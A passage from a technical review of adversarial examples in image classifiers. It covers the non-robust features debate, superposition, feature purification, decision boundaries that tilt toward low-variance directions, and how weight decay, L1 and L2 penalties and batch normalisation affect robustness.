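So the perturbation had to fool the target while the other ten networks still classified the image correctly. He then tested whether the perturbation caused the same error in a newly trained network, and repeated the "next class" experiment with these images. He limited the perturbations to 8/255 in L∞ and 2.5 in L2. The L2 limit was five times the one Ilyas and colleagues used.

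| Attack | Fools the target | Transfers to a new network | Correct after training on relabelled images | Next class after training on relabelled images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, L∞ | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's attack, L∞ | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, L2 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's attack, L2 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

Nakkiran's perturbations fooled the target network almost every time but rarely fooled other networks, and a new network trained on them learned nothing useful. Each network therefore seems to have weaknesses of its own as well as shared ones. Nakkiran also built a toy dataset of black and white squares in which no fragile pattern predicts the label, and showed that fitting wrong labels in this dataset was enough to make a network fragile.

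*Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) replies that the original team never claimed that all adversarial examples come from useful features. The team claimed that fixing a network's accidental flaws will not remove adversarial examples while useful fragile patterns remain. The reply adds that Nakkiran's result strengthens the link between useful features and transfer, because a new network learned nothing from the perturbations that did not transfer.

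The reply is sound, but it leaves a weaker claim than the paper's title suggests. An attacker needs only one successful perturbation, so a network without non-robust features could still fail through its individual flaws. Engstrom and colleagues also cite the 43.7% against 16.2% result as evidence that networks learn the fragile patterns in preference to the visible ones. Nakkiran's standard PGD attack under the L∞ norm reversed that result, with 23.7% against 40.4%, so this evidence depends on the attack and the perturbation budget.

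### Do the patterns help under other training methods?

Li and colleagues argue that a real feature should be useful to more than one kind of learner. They compared supervised training, which uses labels, with three methods that learn from images alone. Contrastive learning trains a network to represent two altered copies of an image in a similar way, masked image modelling trains it to fill in hidden patches, and the third method trains a diffusion model. They then added a linear classifier on top of each trained network and measured its accuracy on the original test images.

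The table shows results on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. It gives each result as a share of the accuracy that the same method reached with natural training images.

| Training method | Robust dataset | Non-robust dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| Diffusion | 0.86 | 0.14 |
| Contrastive | 0.78 | 0.07 |

Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts for one training method rather than real features of the images. However, their comparison puts non-robust features at a disadvantage. Each image in the non-robust dataset is a random photograph with a small perturbation, and its label matches only the perturbation. A method that trains without labels is likely to learn features of the photograph itself, which are useless for predicting the labels in this dataset.

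Another of their experiments started from random noise instead of photographs, which avoids part of this problem. They extracted fragile patterns from a contrastive network trained on CIFAR-10 and used them to train new networks. A new contrastive network reached 60.0% accuracy, but a supervised one reached only 18.7%. Methods that train without labels can therefore learn from fragile patterns, but these are largely different from the ones that supervised networks learn from.

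Adversarial examples also transferred well between supervised networks of three different designs, but poorly between networks trained by different methods, even when the design was the same. In one test, an attack on the contrastive loss reduced classification accuracy only from 78.5% to 70.3%, while an attack on the classification loss reduced it to 0.8%. A simpler version of the contrastive attack, which only moved the image's internal representation, reduced accuracy to 33.2%, so the separation between methods is not absolute.

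These results are consistent with the finding that fragile patterns predict the labels of new photographs, but they show that the data alone do not determine which patterns a network learns. If they did, adversarial examples would transfer between networks trained by different methods about as well as they do between supervised networks.

### Too many features in too few dimensions

Another explanation places the weakness in how networks store features. A hidden layer with n units represents each input as a list of n numbers, and many researchers think that it represents a feature as a direction in that n-dimensional space. Only n directions can be perpendicular to each other. A network that needs more features must let their directions overlap, which researchers call superposition. If feature i has direction vᵢ, of length 1, and activation aᵢ, the layer's measurement of feature j is

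aⱼ + Σ over i ≠ j of aᵢ (vᵢ · vⱼ).

The sum is interference from the other features. Suppose there are 1,000 features, and each of the other 999 overlaps with feature j by +0.1 or −0.1. If ten of them are active at a strength of 1, the interference is typically about 0.3 because the terms partly cancel. An attacker who changes all 999 by 0.02, each in the harmful direction, adds about 2, which is enough to outweigh feature j at its full strength of 1.

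*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage and colleagues, 2022) first reported that vulnerability rises with the number of features packed into each dimension. Elhage and colleagues were cautious about how far this explains adversarial examples in practice. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) extended this work using small networks that compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and then reconstruct them. Such a network packs in more features when fewer are active at once. Gorton and Lewis varied how many were active across 30 networks and found that those with more packing were generally more vulnerable. Adversarial training reduced the packing, and the average interference between features was about twice as high in the ordinary networks as in the robust ones.

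Packing did not fully determine robustness even in these toy networks. Vulnerability dipped at the level of packing where pairs of features share one direction with opposite signs. The adversarially trained networks were often more robust than their amount of packing predicted, so how the features are arranged seems to matter as well as how many there are.

The evidence from full-sized image networks is less direct. Gorton and Lewis applied sparse autoencoders to ResNet18 networks trained on ImageNet. These autoencoders approximate a layer's activity using a few entries from a large learned list of features. They were more accurate on adversarially trained networks, which suggests less packing. PGD also increased the number of active features in the last stage from about 126 to 351. But a network that has discarded its non-robust features would also have fewer features to store, so the account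 of Ilyas and colleagues predicts less packing too. Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that they could not test how changing the packing in a real network affects its robustness.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, connected the packing of features to the transfer of attacks between networks. They trained small linear networks to pass evidence about many classes through a narrow layer. Correlations in the data influenced how the networks arranged the classes, and as the arrangements in different networks became more alike, the share of attacks that transferred rose from 5% to 98%. The perturbations PGD found closely matched those their formula predicted, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match. That match is weaker evidence for packing than it looks, because in any linear network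 the best attack follows from the coefficients, whether or not features overlap.

Stevinson and colleagues describe superposition as sufficient but not necessary for adversarial vulnerability. Linear classifiers support the claim that it isn't necessary, because a small perturbation can fool a two-class linear classifier even though it has no hidden layer in which to pack features.

### Feature purification

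Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Feature Purification*, proved that training can mix features even when the network has room to keep them apart. In their model, each input is the sum of a few patterns from a fixed list, plus noise. The patterns are perpendicular to each other, and there are no more of them than input dimensions. When a two-layer ReLU network is trained by gradient descent, its hidden units learn the patterns, but each also picks up a tiny amount of many others, which they call a dense mixture.

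Suppose there are 10,000 patterns and each input contains 20 of them at a strength of 1. A hidden unit has a coefficient of 1 for its own pattern and either +0.05 or −0.05 for each of the others. On an ordinary input, the contributions from the other patterns mostly cancel, leaving about 0.2. An attacker who changes all the patterns at once can cancel the unit's response to its own pattern using a perturbation with an L2 norm of only about 0.2. If the unit responded only to its own pattern, the attacker would need a norm of 1.

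Adversarial training removes the mixtures, a process Allen-Zhu and Li call feature purification. They proved that the resulting network resists every perturbation up to a given size, whereas a network trained in the ordinary way is vulnerable to perturbations of that size. The proof covers only two-layer networks and artificial data. Their CIFAR-10 experiments illustrate the idea but do not show how much of the vulnerability it explains.

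The theory and the packing account differ on whether a network must give up some features to become robust. Gorton and Lewis point out that it must if networks are fragile because they store more features than they have dimensions. If the cause is instead an unnecessary mixture, a network can become robust and keep the features it needs.

### A mismatch between the data and the attacker's measure

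Ilyas and colleagues tested the effects of changing the data and changing the learner. Under an L2 attack of 0.25, ordinary training on the original images gave a robust accuracy of 4.5%. Changing only the images raised it to 48.2%, and changing only the training objective raised it to 82.5%, so neither the data nor the learner is solely responsible. Calling the data "poor" is also misleading, because the labels are correct and the fragile patterns help to classify new photographs. The problem is mainly that changes people consider small can alter patterns that predict the label.

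Ilyas and colleagues make this precise for two classes with Gaussian noise. The most accurate classifier weights each feature by its average signal divided by the variance of its noise. If one feature has a signal of 1 and noise with a standard deviation of 1, and another has a signal of 0.1 and noise with a standard deviation of 0.05, the weights are 1 and 40. This classifier errs on only 1.3% of clean inputs, but a perturbation of 0.125 takes a typical input to the decision boundary. That change is small in the L2 norm, but it is 2.5 standard deviations relative to the second feature's noise, which would rarely happen by chance.

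A classifier that used only the first input would have a margin of 1 at the same point but would misclassify 16% of clean examples. Adversarial training moves the classifier towards this solution by treating every input as noisier than it is, which most reduces the influence of the least noisy ones. It therefore gives the learner information about the attacker that is not in the images or their labels.

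Some of the vulnerability comes from defects in the learner rather than from the mismatch. Nakkiran's perturbations exploit flaws of a single network, and the dense mixtures that Allen-Zhu and Li describe arise in training but are not patterns in the data.

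## How do a network's coefficients set its sensitivity?

A classifier's fragility depends on which features it uses and how strongly its score responds to them. The coefficients set the strength of that response. In a linear classifier, the easiest case to check, it is only partly right that weak regularisation causes fragility by allowing large coefficients, which should turn small input changes into large score changes.

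### The worst change to a linear score

A linear classifier computes the score s = w·x + b and takes the label from its sign. A perturbation δ changes the score by w·δ, the sum of all the products wᵢδᵢ. Under an L∞ budget, the attacker does most damage by moving every input by the full ε, as FGSM does, so the largest possible change is

ε Σᵢ |wᵢ| = ε‖w‖₁,

where ‖w‖₁, the L1 norm of w, is the sum of the absolute coefficients. For 784 inputs with a mean absolute coefficient of 0.05, an ε of 0.1 gives a change of 784 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 3.92. Logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, turns a score s into the probability 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). A change of 3.92 can take a score from 1.96 to −1.96, which lowers the probability of the correct label from 88% to 12%.

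The change grows in proportion to the number of inputs, although no single input moves by more than ε. Goodfellow and colleagues argue, mainly on this basis, that linear behaviour in many dimensions is enough to produce adversarial examples. They trained a logistic regression to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and it misclassified 1.6% of clean images and 99% of images perturbed with ε = 0.25.

Tanay and Griffin objected in 2016 that the score w·x grows with the number of inputs, as does the change a perturbation makes to it, so the ratio of the two need not change. They enlarged the 3s and 7s from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels and trained a support vector machine (SVM) on each version. An SVM is a linear classifier trained to keep its boundary away from the examples. Both SVMs had an error rate of 2.7%, and both misclassified 99% of the test digits after a change of about 0.16 per pixel.

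Whether more inputs make a classifier more fragile depends on how its coefficients line up with those inputs. If they are unrelated, as in a random network, the terms of w·x mostly cancel and the score grows only as the square root of the number of inputs, so the classifier becomes more fragile as inputs are added. If the coefficients follow a real difference between the classes, the score grows as fast as the change an attack can cause in it. Tanay and Griffin built an extreme case from images of 100 × 100 pixels, in which the left half was random noise and the right half was entirely black for one class and entirely white for the other. Their SVM learned coefficients near zero on the left and nearly equal ones on the right. An attacker has to turn the whole right half grey to reach the SVM's boundary, which means changing each of 5,000 pixels by 0.5. Linear behaviour in many dimensions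 is therefore not enough to make a classifier vulnerable.

### Adversarial training compared with an L1 penalty

For logistic regression, the worst-case loss has an exact formula. The ordinary loss on an example with label y = +1 or −1 is log(1 + exp(−y(w·x + b))). The attacker can lower y(w·x + b) by ε‖w‖₁, so adversarial training minimises the average of

log(1 + exp(ε‖w‖₁ − y(w·x + b))).

The version that Goodfellow and colleagues printed also multiplies ε‖w‖₁ by y, which is correct only for the label +1. They compared adversarial training with an L1 penalty, which adds the same norm outside the loss:

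log(1 + exp(−y(w·x + b))) + λ‖w‖₁.

Both formulas penalise a larger sum of absolute coefficients, but an L1 penalty always applies the same pressure, λ, towards smaller coefficients. In adversarial training, the pressure from each example is ε times the probability that the classifier assigns to the wrong label under attack. Suppose the attack can shift scores by 3.92. If an example has a score of 4 for the correct label, the probability of the wrong label under attack is 48%. For an example with a score of 14, that probability is about 0.004%, so the pressure is more than 10,000 times weaker. The L1 penalty keeps shrinking the coefficients even when every example scores that high.

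Goodfellow and colleagues add that an L1 penalty overestimates the damage an attacker can do even more when there are several classes. It assumes that the attacker can choose a separate perturbation for each label, but a single perturbation is rarely the worst for all of them. The overestimate is larger still in a deep network. The penalty strength λ therefore has to be much smaller than the ε that the classifier should resist. Adversarial training also has a drawback. If the classifier already fits the data poorly, the training keeps penalising the coefficients and makes the fit worse.

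Adversarial training does not necessarily keep the coefficients small either. The score of a correctly classified example has a size of ‖w‖₁ times D, its L∞ distance from the boundary, so its worst-case loss equals

log(1 + exp(−‖w‖₁(D − ε))).

When every example's distance D from the boundary is larger than ε, doubling all the coefficients lowers the loss. Adversarial training penalises boundaries that pass within ε of the examples, and it penalises large coefficients only when the boundary passes that close.

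### Why the length of w matters at all

Multiplying a linear classifier's w and b by the same positive constant does not change any of its labels. In the example with 784 inputs, ‖w‖₁ is 39.2, so an input with a score of 1.96 is at an L∞ distance of 1.96/39.2 = 0.05 from the boundary. If w and b were ten times smaller, the score would be 0.196 and ‖w‖₁ would be 3.92, so the distance would still be 0.05. Shrinking the coefficients of a finished linear classifier therefore does not make it more robust. Regularisation can help only if it changes the direction of w that training produces, and it is not obvious why a penalty on length should do that.

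Tanay and Griffin (2018), in *A New Angle on L2 Regularization*, explain this through the loss. Let d(x) be the signed L2 distance from x to the boundary. The score is then s(x) = ‖w‖ d(x), where ‖w‖ is the ordinary L2 length of w, and the loss on an example is

log(1 + exp(−‖w‖ y d(x))).

The length of w scales each example's distance from the boundary before that distance enters the loss. The table shows how fast the loss falls as the boundary moves away from an example, as a share of the fastest rate possible for that length of w.

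| Position of the example | ‖w‖ = 0.01 | ‖w‖ = 1 | ‖w‖ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong side, 0.5 from the boundary | 0.50 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Right side, 0.1 from the boundary | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.00005 |
| Right side, 1 from the boundary | 0.50 | 0.27 | almost 0 |

With a long w, only misclassified examples have a noticeable effect, and an example that is barely on the right side counts as finished. With a short w, all examples count almost equally, and the average loss is approximately

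log 2 − ½‖w‖ d_adv,

where d_adv is the average of y d(x) over the training set. For a given short length, the best w is the one that maximises this average distance. An L2 penalty keeps w short, so it shifts training from correcting the last few errors towards moving the boundary away from the data as a whole.

This is compatible with the finding of Soudry and colleagues that letting w grow without limit leads to the maximum-margin classifier, because the two results concern different distances. When w is long and no example is misclassified, the little remaining loss comes from the examples nearest the boundary, so training maximises the smallest distance, whereas a short w maximises the average distance. A few odd examples can make the resulting boundaries very different.

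### Tilted boundaries

The average distance depends on a single angle. Let i and j be the centroids, or mean images, of two equally large classes, and let ŵ be w divided by its length. The examples of class j lie on average ŵ·j + b/‖w‖ from the boundary, and those of class i lie −(ŵ·i + b/‖w‖) from it. Averaging the two cancels the constant and leaves ½ŵ·(j − i), so

d_adv = ½‖j − i‖ cos θ,

where θ is the angle between w and the line joining the centroids. If the centroids are 2 apart, the average distance is 1.0 when the boundary is perpendicular to that line (θ = 0). It is 0.5 at a tilt of 60 degrees and only 0.087 at 85 degrees.

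A strongly tilted boundary can still classify almost every image correctly. Suppose the data have a variance of 1 along one direction and 10⁻⁶ along another. Tanay and Griffin (2016) calculated that tilting the boundary along the second direction from 9 to 81 degrees changes the labels of only 0.2% of the examples. The data hardly extend in that direction, so the boundary can pass very close to them without cutting through. If w initially leans 9 degrees away from the line between the centroids, the tilt also reduces the average distance from the images to the boundary to about a sixth of its original value.

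To see why a classifier would tilt like this, they replaced 5% of the black and white half-images with pure noise. An SVM that was allowed to misclassify some examples did not fit the noise images and tilted by only 3 degrees. An SVM that had to classify every training image correctly used a direction that happened to separate the noise images, and tilted by 87 degrees. This maximised the smallest distance between an image and the boundary, but reduced the average distance by a factor of about 20. Although this classifier was linear, the perturbations that fooled it were barely visible and looked like noise, much like those that fool deep networks.

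Real digits gave a similar result. For 3s and 7s, the tilt rose from 4 degrees with the strongest regularisation to 83 degrees with the weakest, which reduces the average distance to about an eighth. The coefficients looked like the average 3 minus the average 7 when regularisation was strong, but like noise when it was weak. The noisy coefficients were largest along directions in which the images vary little, but did not extend into directions with no variation, where tilting cannot help fit any example.

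Tanay and Griffin (2018) repeated the experiment for every pair of digits, with 81 penalty strengths and 3,000 training images per class. Training error was lowest with a weak penalty, average distance was greatest with a strong one, and test error was lowest in between. Pairs that are hard to tell apart, such as 7s and 9s, were more prone to strong tilting than easy pairs such as 0s and 1s. However, the average distance is an incomplete measure because the constant b cancels out of it. With the strongest penalty, the SVM for 1s and 8s had a very high error rate because its boundary was at the correct angle but in the wrong place.

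These experiments show that weak regularisation can make linear classifiers fragile, but some tilts improve accuracy. In the earlier example of two features with Gaussian noise, the most accurate linear classifier has a tilt of 83 degrees. The untilted classifier has eight times the average distance but makes about twelve times as many errors on clean inputs, because the tilt follows a pattern that predicts the label. Tanay and Griffin distinguish tilts that improve accuracy from tilts that only fit chance patterns in the training set.

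### Which directions an L2 penalty shrinks

In a linear model with squared loss and uncorrelated inputs, an L2 penalty shrinks the coefficients of low-variance inputs by a larger proportion than those of high-variance inputs. It multiplies the coefficient of an input with variance v by v/(v + λ). With λ = 0.01, the coefficient keeps 99% of its size if the variance is 1, but only 9% if the variance is 0.001. The penalty therefore acts mainly on the low-variance directions in which boundaries tilt.

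This protection depends on the units of the inputs. Suppose a pixel near the edge of the image varies with a standard deviation of only 0.001. Normalising the pixels to equal variance, a common preparation step, multiplies this pixel's values by 1,000. A coefficient of 0.1 on the normalised pixel then has the same effect as a coefficient of 100 on the original, but the penalty applies only to the 0.1. When Tanay and Griffin normalised the pixels of the 3s and 7s, the tilt rose to 86 degrees even with the penalty that gave the best accuracy, and the test error was only 1.2%. After whitening, which rescales the data to equal variance along its main directions of variation, the tilt was almost 90 degrees and a change of about 10⁻¹⁸ was enough to fool the classifier. They conclude that L2 regularisation is effective only when it acts directly on pixel values. It may therefore be less effective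 in deep networks, where most coefficients multiply internal signals.

Shrinking the coefficients in low-variance directions can also be a mistake. In *Adversarial Vulnerability due to On-Manifold Inseparability*, Haldar, Xing and colleagues (2024) give the example of telling birds from insects by wing length and the presence of a beak. Wing length varies a lot and separates most of the animals, but a hummingbird can have shorter wings than a large insect. The beak feature separates them all but varies much less. For logistic regression and a two-layer linear network, they show that the number of gradient-descent steps needed to learn the coefficients in a low-variance direction grows with the square of the ratio of the larger standard deviation to the smaller. If the beak feature's standard deviation is a tenth of wing length's, learning its coefficient takes about a hundred times as many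 steps. Meanwhile, training can reach a low loss with a boundary that relies too heavily on wing length and passes close to some of the animals.

The classifier in this example is fragile because it uses a low-variance direction too little, whereas Tanay and Griffin's classifiers used such directions too much. The cases differ in how far apart the classes are along the direction. Birds and insects are far apart in the beak feature, so relying on it widens the margin, but the noise images were separable only by tiny, accidental differences. An L2 penalty would hold back the beak coefficient as well as those that fit the noise, because its effect on each coefficient depends only on how much that coefficient reduces the loss.

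### Coefficients that the data never train

Some input directions don't vary in the training data. In handwritten digits, for example, a corner pixel may be black, with a value of zero, in every image. The gradient for a first-layer coefficient is proportional to its input, so the coefficients for that pixel get no gradient and keep the random values they had before training. These values have no effect on the network's output for training images, but an attacker can use them to change the output by brightening the pixel.

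Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, analyse this in a network with d inputs whose training data leave ℓ directions unused. If k of the m hidden units are active for an input, then with high probability the input gradient of the score has a length of at least

√(kℓ/(2md))

in the unused directions, however long the network trains. With half of the units active and half of the directions unused, that is 0.35. If the network behaved linearly, a perturbation of length 10 in the steepest unused direction would change the score by at least 3.5. With 784 inputs of size around 1, the input itself has a length of 28.

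A steep gradient does not guarantee an adversarial example, so Melamed and colleagues also proved that one exists, and that a single direction produces one for every input from the data subspace. Their proof requires ℓ to be at least 32(m − 1) log(m²d), which they consider a technical limitation. With 784 inputs, the proof covers networks with at most three hidden units. It also assumes that only the first layer is trained.

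Weight decay removes these leftover values. The loss gives them no gradient, so nothing opposes the decay, and each step multiplies them by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ is the decay strength. After T steps, the share that remains is

(1 − ηλ)ᵀ.

With a learning rate of 0.1, a weight decay of 0.0005 removes 0.005% of a coefficient's value at each step. If training on the data doesn't otherwise change the coefficient, 61% of its initial value remains after 10,000 steps and 0.7% after 100,000. Decay therefore has the same effect on these coefficients as starting from smaller random values. Melamed and colleagues tested the effect of smaller starting values in a small experiment with a three-layer network. They projected MNIST onto 32 dimensions and divided the initial first-layer coefficients by increasing amounts. As the initial coefficients shrank, the attack needed larger perturbations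 to fool the network, but there was almost no effect when the attack was restricted to the 32 dimensions that the data used.

Haldar, Xing and Song (2024), in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, reply that this weakness depends on large initial values and on stopping training at a finite time. As training continues, the trained coefficients keep growing, so the initial values that training leaves unchanged become negligible next to them. This is correct in theory, but the growth can be extremely slow. In a linear classifier on separable data, for instance, the trained coefficients grow only logarithmically with the number of steps.

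Another proposed cause would remain after full training. If each cluster of images has its own fixed offset in directions that otherwise carry no information, a network can use its coefficients in those directions as additional constants, and training will increase them. In simulations with 1,000 examples, smaller initial values or weight decay improved robustness only slightly. Adding a grey border to MNIST images, which gives the network more inputs but no more information, made the network more fragile. ResNet-18 networks that told dogs from churches with 99% accuracy were also more fragile when the photographs had 320 × 320 pixels than when they had 64 × 64.

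The resolution result contrasts with Tanay and Griffin's finding that enlarged digits were no easier to attack. They enlarged small images by interpolation, which adds no detail, and used a linear classifier. Larger photographs contain fine textures that may help predict the label, so fragile but useful patterns could explain the result for dogs and churches just as well as unused directions can.

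Leftover coefficients are probably not the main cause of fragility in trained image networks. Haldar and colleagues note in their later paper that reducing the dimension of the data before training has not made networks as robust in practice as expected. *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) compared adversarial perturbations with the directions in which the training images vary. The perturbations generally lay away from the directions of high variance, but the individual directions that contributed most were in the middle of the variance range rather than at the bottom. Coefficients learned along directions with some variation explain this pattern better than random values left over in directions with none.

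### From one layer to many

Each layer of a deep ReLU network multiplies its input by a matrix of coefficients and adds constants before applying ReLU. The spectral norm ‖W‖ of a matrix W is the largest factor by which it can lengthen a vector. The constants cancel when two inputs are compared, and ReLU never moves two signals further apart. The first layer can therefore enlarge a perturbation by at most ‖W₁‖, the second by at most ‖W₂‖, and so on. For a network N with L layers,

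|N(x + δ) − N(x)| ≤ ‖W_L‖ ⋯ ‖W₂‖ ‖W₁‖ ‖δ‖,

where ‖δ‖ is the L2 size of the perturbation. Small differences in the layers multiply. Ten layers with a norm of 1.5 allow a 58-fold increase, while ten with a norm of 1.2 allow a 6-fold one. The spectral norm of a matrix is never larger than the square root of the sum of its squared coefficients, so weight decay lowers an upper limit on the network's sensitivity.

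But a network with a smaller upper limit on its sensitivity is not necessarily more robust. The two hand-built networks with 784 inputs in Vardi and colleagues' analysis show how misleading the limit can be. The output has size 1 on every training example, and dividing this by the product of the norms gives a distance within which no perturbation can change the label.

| Network | Sum of squared coefficients | Product of norms | Guaranteed distance | Actual distance |
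|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust | 1,572 | 2 | 0.5 | at least 14 |
| Fragile | 785 | 1 | 1 | about 1.4 |

The fragile network has smaller coefficients and a better guarantee than the robust one, but its boundary is about ten times closer to the examples. The product of norms is how much a perturbation would grow if every layer enlarged it as much as possible. This cannot happen in the robust network because negative constants keep most of its hidden units switched off, but the product does not include the constants.

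Tanay and Griffin avoid this looseness by looking at one image at a time. A ReLU network is exactly linear in a small region around almost every image, so its score there is

s(x) = ‖∇ₓs‖ d(x),

where ∇ₓs is the input gradient of the score and d(x) is the distance to the boundary if the linear piece continued that far. The length of the gradient now rescales the loss as ‖w‖ did for a linear classifier. Weight decay shrinks the coefficients of every layer and so tends to shorten the gradient, which makes training count correctly classified images as well as errors. Tanay and Griffin therefore describe strong weight decay as a simple form of adversarial training. The analogy weakens if the network bends before the boundary, since d(x) is then no longer the true distance, and in their experience weight decay helped less as networks became more nonlinear.

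### Normalisation layers

Most modern image networks contain normalisation layers, which break the link between small coefficients and low sensitivity. In batch normalisation, a common type, a hidden unit first computes z = w·h from the signals h of the previous layer. The network then subtracts the mean of z over a batch of images, divides by its standard deviation, and applies two further learned numbers, a gain g and a shift c:

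output = g (z − mean)/(standard deviation) + c.

Suppose z is 2, 4 and 6 for three images. The normalised values are −1.22, 0 and 1.22. Halving every coefficient in w changes z to 1, 2 and 3 but leaves the normalised values the same. The length of w does not affect the output, except slightly through the tiny constant that prevents division by zero. This property is called scale invariance. Weight decay on these coefficients therefore does not directly reduce the network's response to a perturbation. The product of the layers' norms is also meaningful only if it includes the gains and the division by the standard deviation.

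Weight decay still affects how such a network trains. If halving w leaves the output unchanged, a given change to a coefficient has twice the effect after the halving, so the gradient with respect to w doubles. Each step is then four times as large relative to w. Decay on a scale-invariant layer thus acts like a higher learning rate for the direction of w. Training may reach a different network as a result, but this is no reason to expect a more robust one.

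*Does Weight Decay Enhance Training Stability?* (Saether, Kolic and colleagues, 2026) describes a shift in how researchers understand weight decay, from a fixed penalty on complicated models to an influence on the course of training. In the paper's experiments on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, weight decay slowed the rise in the curvature of the loss. But this is curvature with respect to the coefficients, and a network whose loss is flat in that sense can still have scores that change steeply with the pixels.

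Some of the link between coefficients and sensitivity remains because the gains still scale the signals and the last layer usually has no normalisation after it. Scaling down the last layer's coefficients does not by itself change any decision, but it rescales the loss during training, so Tanay and Griffin's explanation can still apply to that layer.

Batch normalisation made a large difference when Haldar and colleagues tested their theory that networks learn slowly in low-variance directions. After 4,000 epochs of ordinary training on CIFAR-10, a convolutional network without batch normalisation had a robust accuracy of about 60% under PGD with ε = 8/255, higher than the 45.8% Madry and colleagues reached with adversarial training. With batch normalisation, longer training brought no improvement. Haldar and colleagues attribute the difference to the margins that the two kinds of network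 tend towards.

Gradient masking is at least as plausible an explanation. Without normalisation, long training can enlarge the scores until PGD gets no useful gradient, whether or not the boundary has moved. With batch normalisation, the layers before it cannot enlarge the scores in this way, so PGD may have kept working. Attacking the same networks without gradients would show which explanation is right.

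## Does weight decay make networks more robust?

Weight decay can make a linear classifier or a small network harder to attack. In larger networks, its clearest benefit is limiting overfitting during adversarial training. Adding some weight decay is not enough to remove adversarial examples. Szegedy and colleagues trained MNIST networks with a weight penalty in 2013 and still found an adversarial example for every image they tried. A stronger penalty might have helped, so the most useful experiments compare several strengths.

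### Early tests of weight decay and dropout

In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues added an L1 penalty to the first layer of a maxout network for MNIST. With a penalty strength of 0.0025, the training error stayed above 5%. Smaller values allowed the network to train successfully but "conferred no regularization benefit".

A rough calculation shows why such a small number was too large. A layer that connects 784 pixels to 240 units has at least 188,160 coefficients. If their absolute values average 0.01, those values add up to 1,882 and the penalty is 4.7. A network that gives all ten digits equal probability has a loss of 2.3, so training can reduce the sum of loss and penalty more by shrinking the coefficients than by learning to recognise digits.

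The experiment is weak evidence against weight decay as a defence. Goodfellow and colleagues do not report how the penalised networks performed under attack, and the "regularization benefit" they did not find may refer only to error on clean test data. In *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay*, Galloway, Tanay and Taylor (2018) also object that it is unclear whether the penalised network was adversarially trained at the same time.

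Goodfellow and colleagues also claim that dropout, pretraining and model averaging do little to reduce vulnerability. Dropout switches off a random selection of hidden units at each training step, so that the network cannot depend on any one of them. All twelve networks in their ensemble used dropout, and FGSM still fooled the ensemble on most images. Even examples aimed at only one of the networks fooled the whole ensemble 87.9% of the time. Dropout is therefore not enough to prevent adversarial examples, even combined with averaging. But the experiment had no matching ensemble without dropout, so it does not show whether dropout helps a little.

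### Weight decay in a linear classifier

Galloway and colleagues tested weight decay on Goodfellow and colleagues' logistic regression for telling 3s from 7s, because the original work reported no such test. They set the initial coefficients to the average image of a 3 minus the average image of a 7, then trained for 10,000 steps with an L2 penalty. The error under FGSM with ε = 0.25 fell from 99% to 59%, while the clean error rose from 1.6% to 4%. FGSM is the strongest L∞ attack on a linear classifier, so a weak attack cannot explain the improvement.

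However, most of the improvement came from the choice of initial coefficients, which reduced the error under attack by 39 percentage points before any training. Training from random coefficients is a better test of weight decay.

| Classifier | Clean error | Error under FGSM, ε = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, no weight decay | 1.6% | 99% |
| Average 3 minus average 7, no training | 5.2% | 60% |
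| Same initial coefficients, L2 penalty | 4% | 59% |
| Random initial coefficients, L2 penalty | 4% | 64% |
| Random initial coefficients, L1 penalty | 4% | 43% |
| Adversarial training with FGSM | 4% | 29% |

Weight decay alone greatly improved robustness, although adversarial training improved it more at about the same clean error. The L1 penalty worked better than the L2 penalty because the L∞ distance from an image to the boundary depends on the sum of the absolute coefficients, which the L1 penalty reduces directly.

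The L2-penalised classifier's remaining errors are also more understandable. The perturbations that fool the original classifier look like noise, but those that fool the penalised one visibly add an average 3 to an image of a 7, or an average 7 to an image of a 3. Galloway and colleagues consider some of the resulting digits ambiguous even to people.

Galloway and colleagues prefer the L2 penalty despite its higher error under FGSM, because the other defences fail under an L0 attack. This kind of attack limits how many pixels the attacker can change, but not how much each one changes. They turned a small number of pixels to full brightness, choosing those with the most extreme coefficients. After this, the adversarially trained classifier did no better than guessing. The L2-penalised classifier was reasonably robust to both this attack and FGSM.

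The difference comes from how the coefficients are spread over the pixels. Suppose one classifier has 784 coefficients of size 0.05, while another has 20 of size 1.96 and the rest are zero. The absolute coefficients add up to 39.2 in both, so changing every pixel by 0.25 can shift either score by up to 9.8. Changing 20 pixels by 1 can shift the first score by up to 1 and the second by up to 39.2. The L2 length of the coefficients is 1.4 in the first classifier and 8.8 in the second, so an L2 penalty strongly favours the first. An L1 penalty is the same for both, and Galloway and colleagues found that a strong L1 penalty left the classifier open to the same L0 attack.

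Adversarial training with FGSM produced such concentrated coefficients regardless of their initial values, even when combined with an L2 penalty. Goodfellow and colleagues had expected the pressure on the coefficients to fade once the classifier became confident in its correct answers. Galloway and colleagues found that it did not fade with a perturbation budget of 0.25, because many digits stay too close to the decision boundary for the classifier to be confident about them under attack.

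### Small convolutional networks

Tanay and Griffin trained LeNet, a small convolutional network, on MNIST with two strengths of weight decay, 0.0001 and 0.1, and kept all other settings the same. They used momentum, which carries part of each step into the next and so multiplies the effect of the decay. Over the 50 epochs, a weight changed only by decay would keep about 99.5% of its value with the weaker decay and less than 1% with the stronger, so the experiment compares strong decay with almost none.

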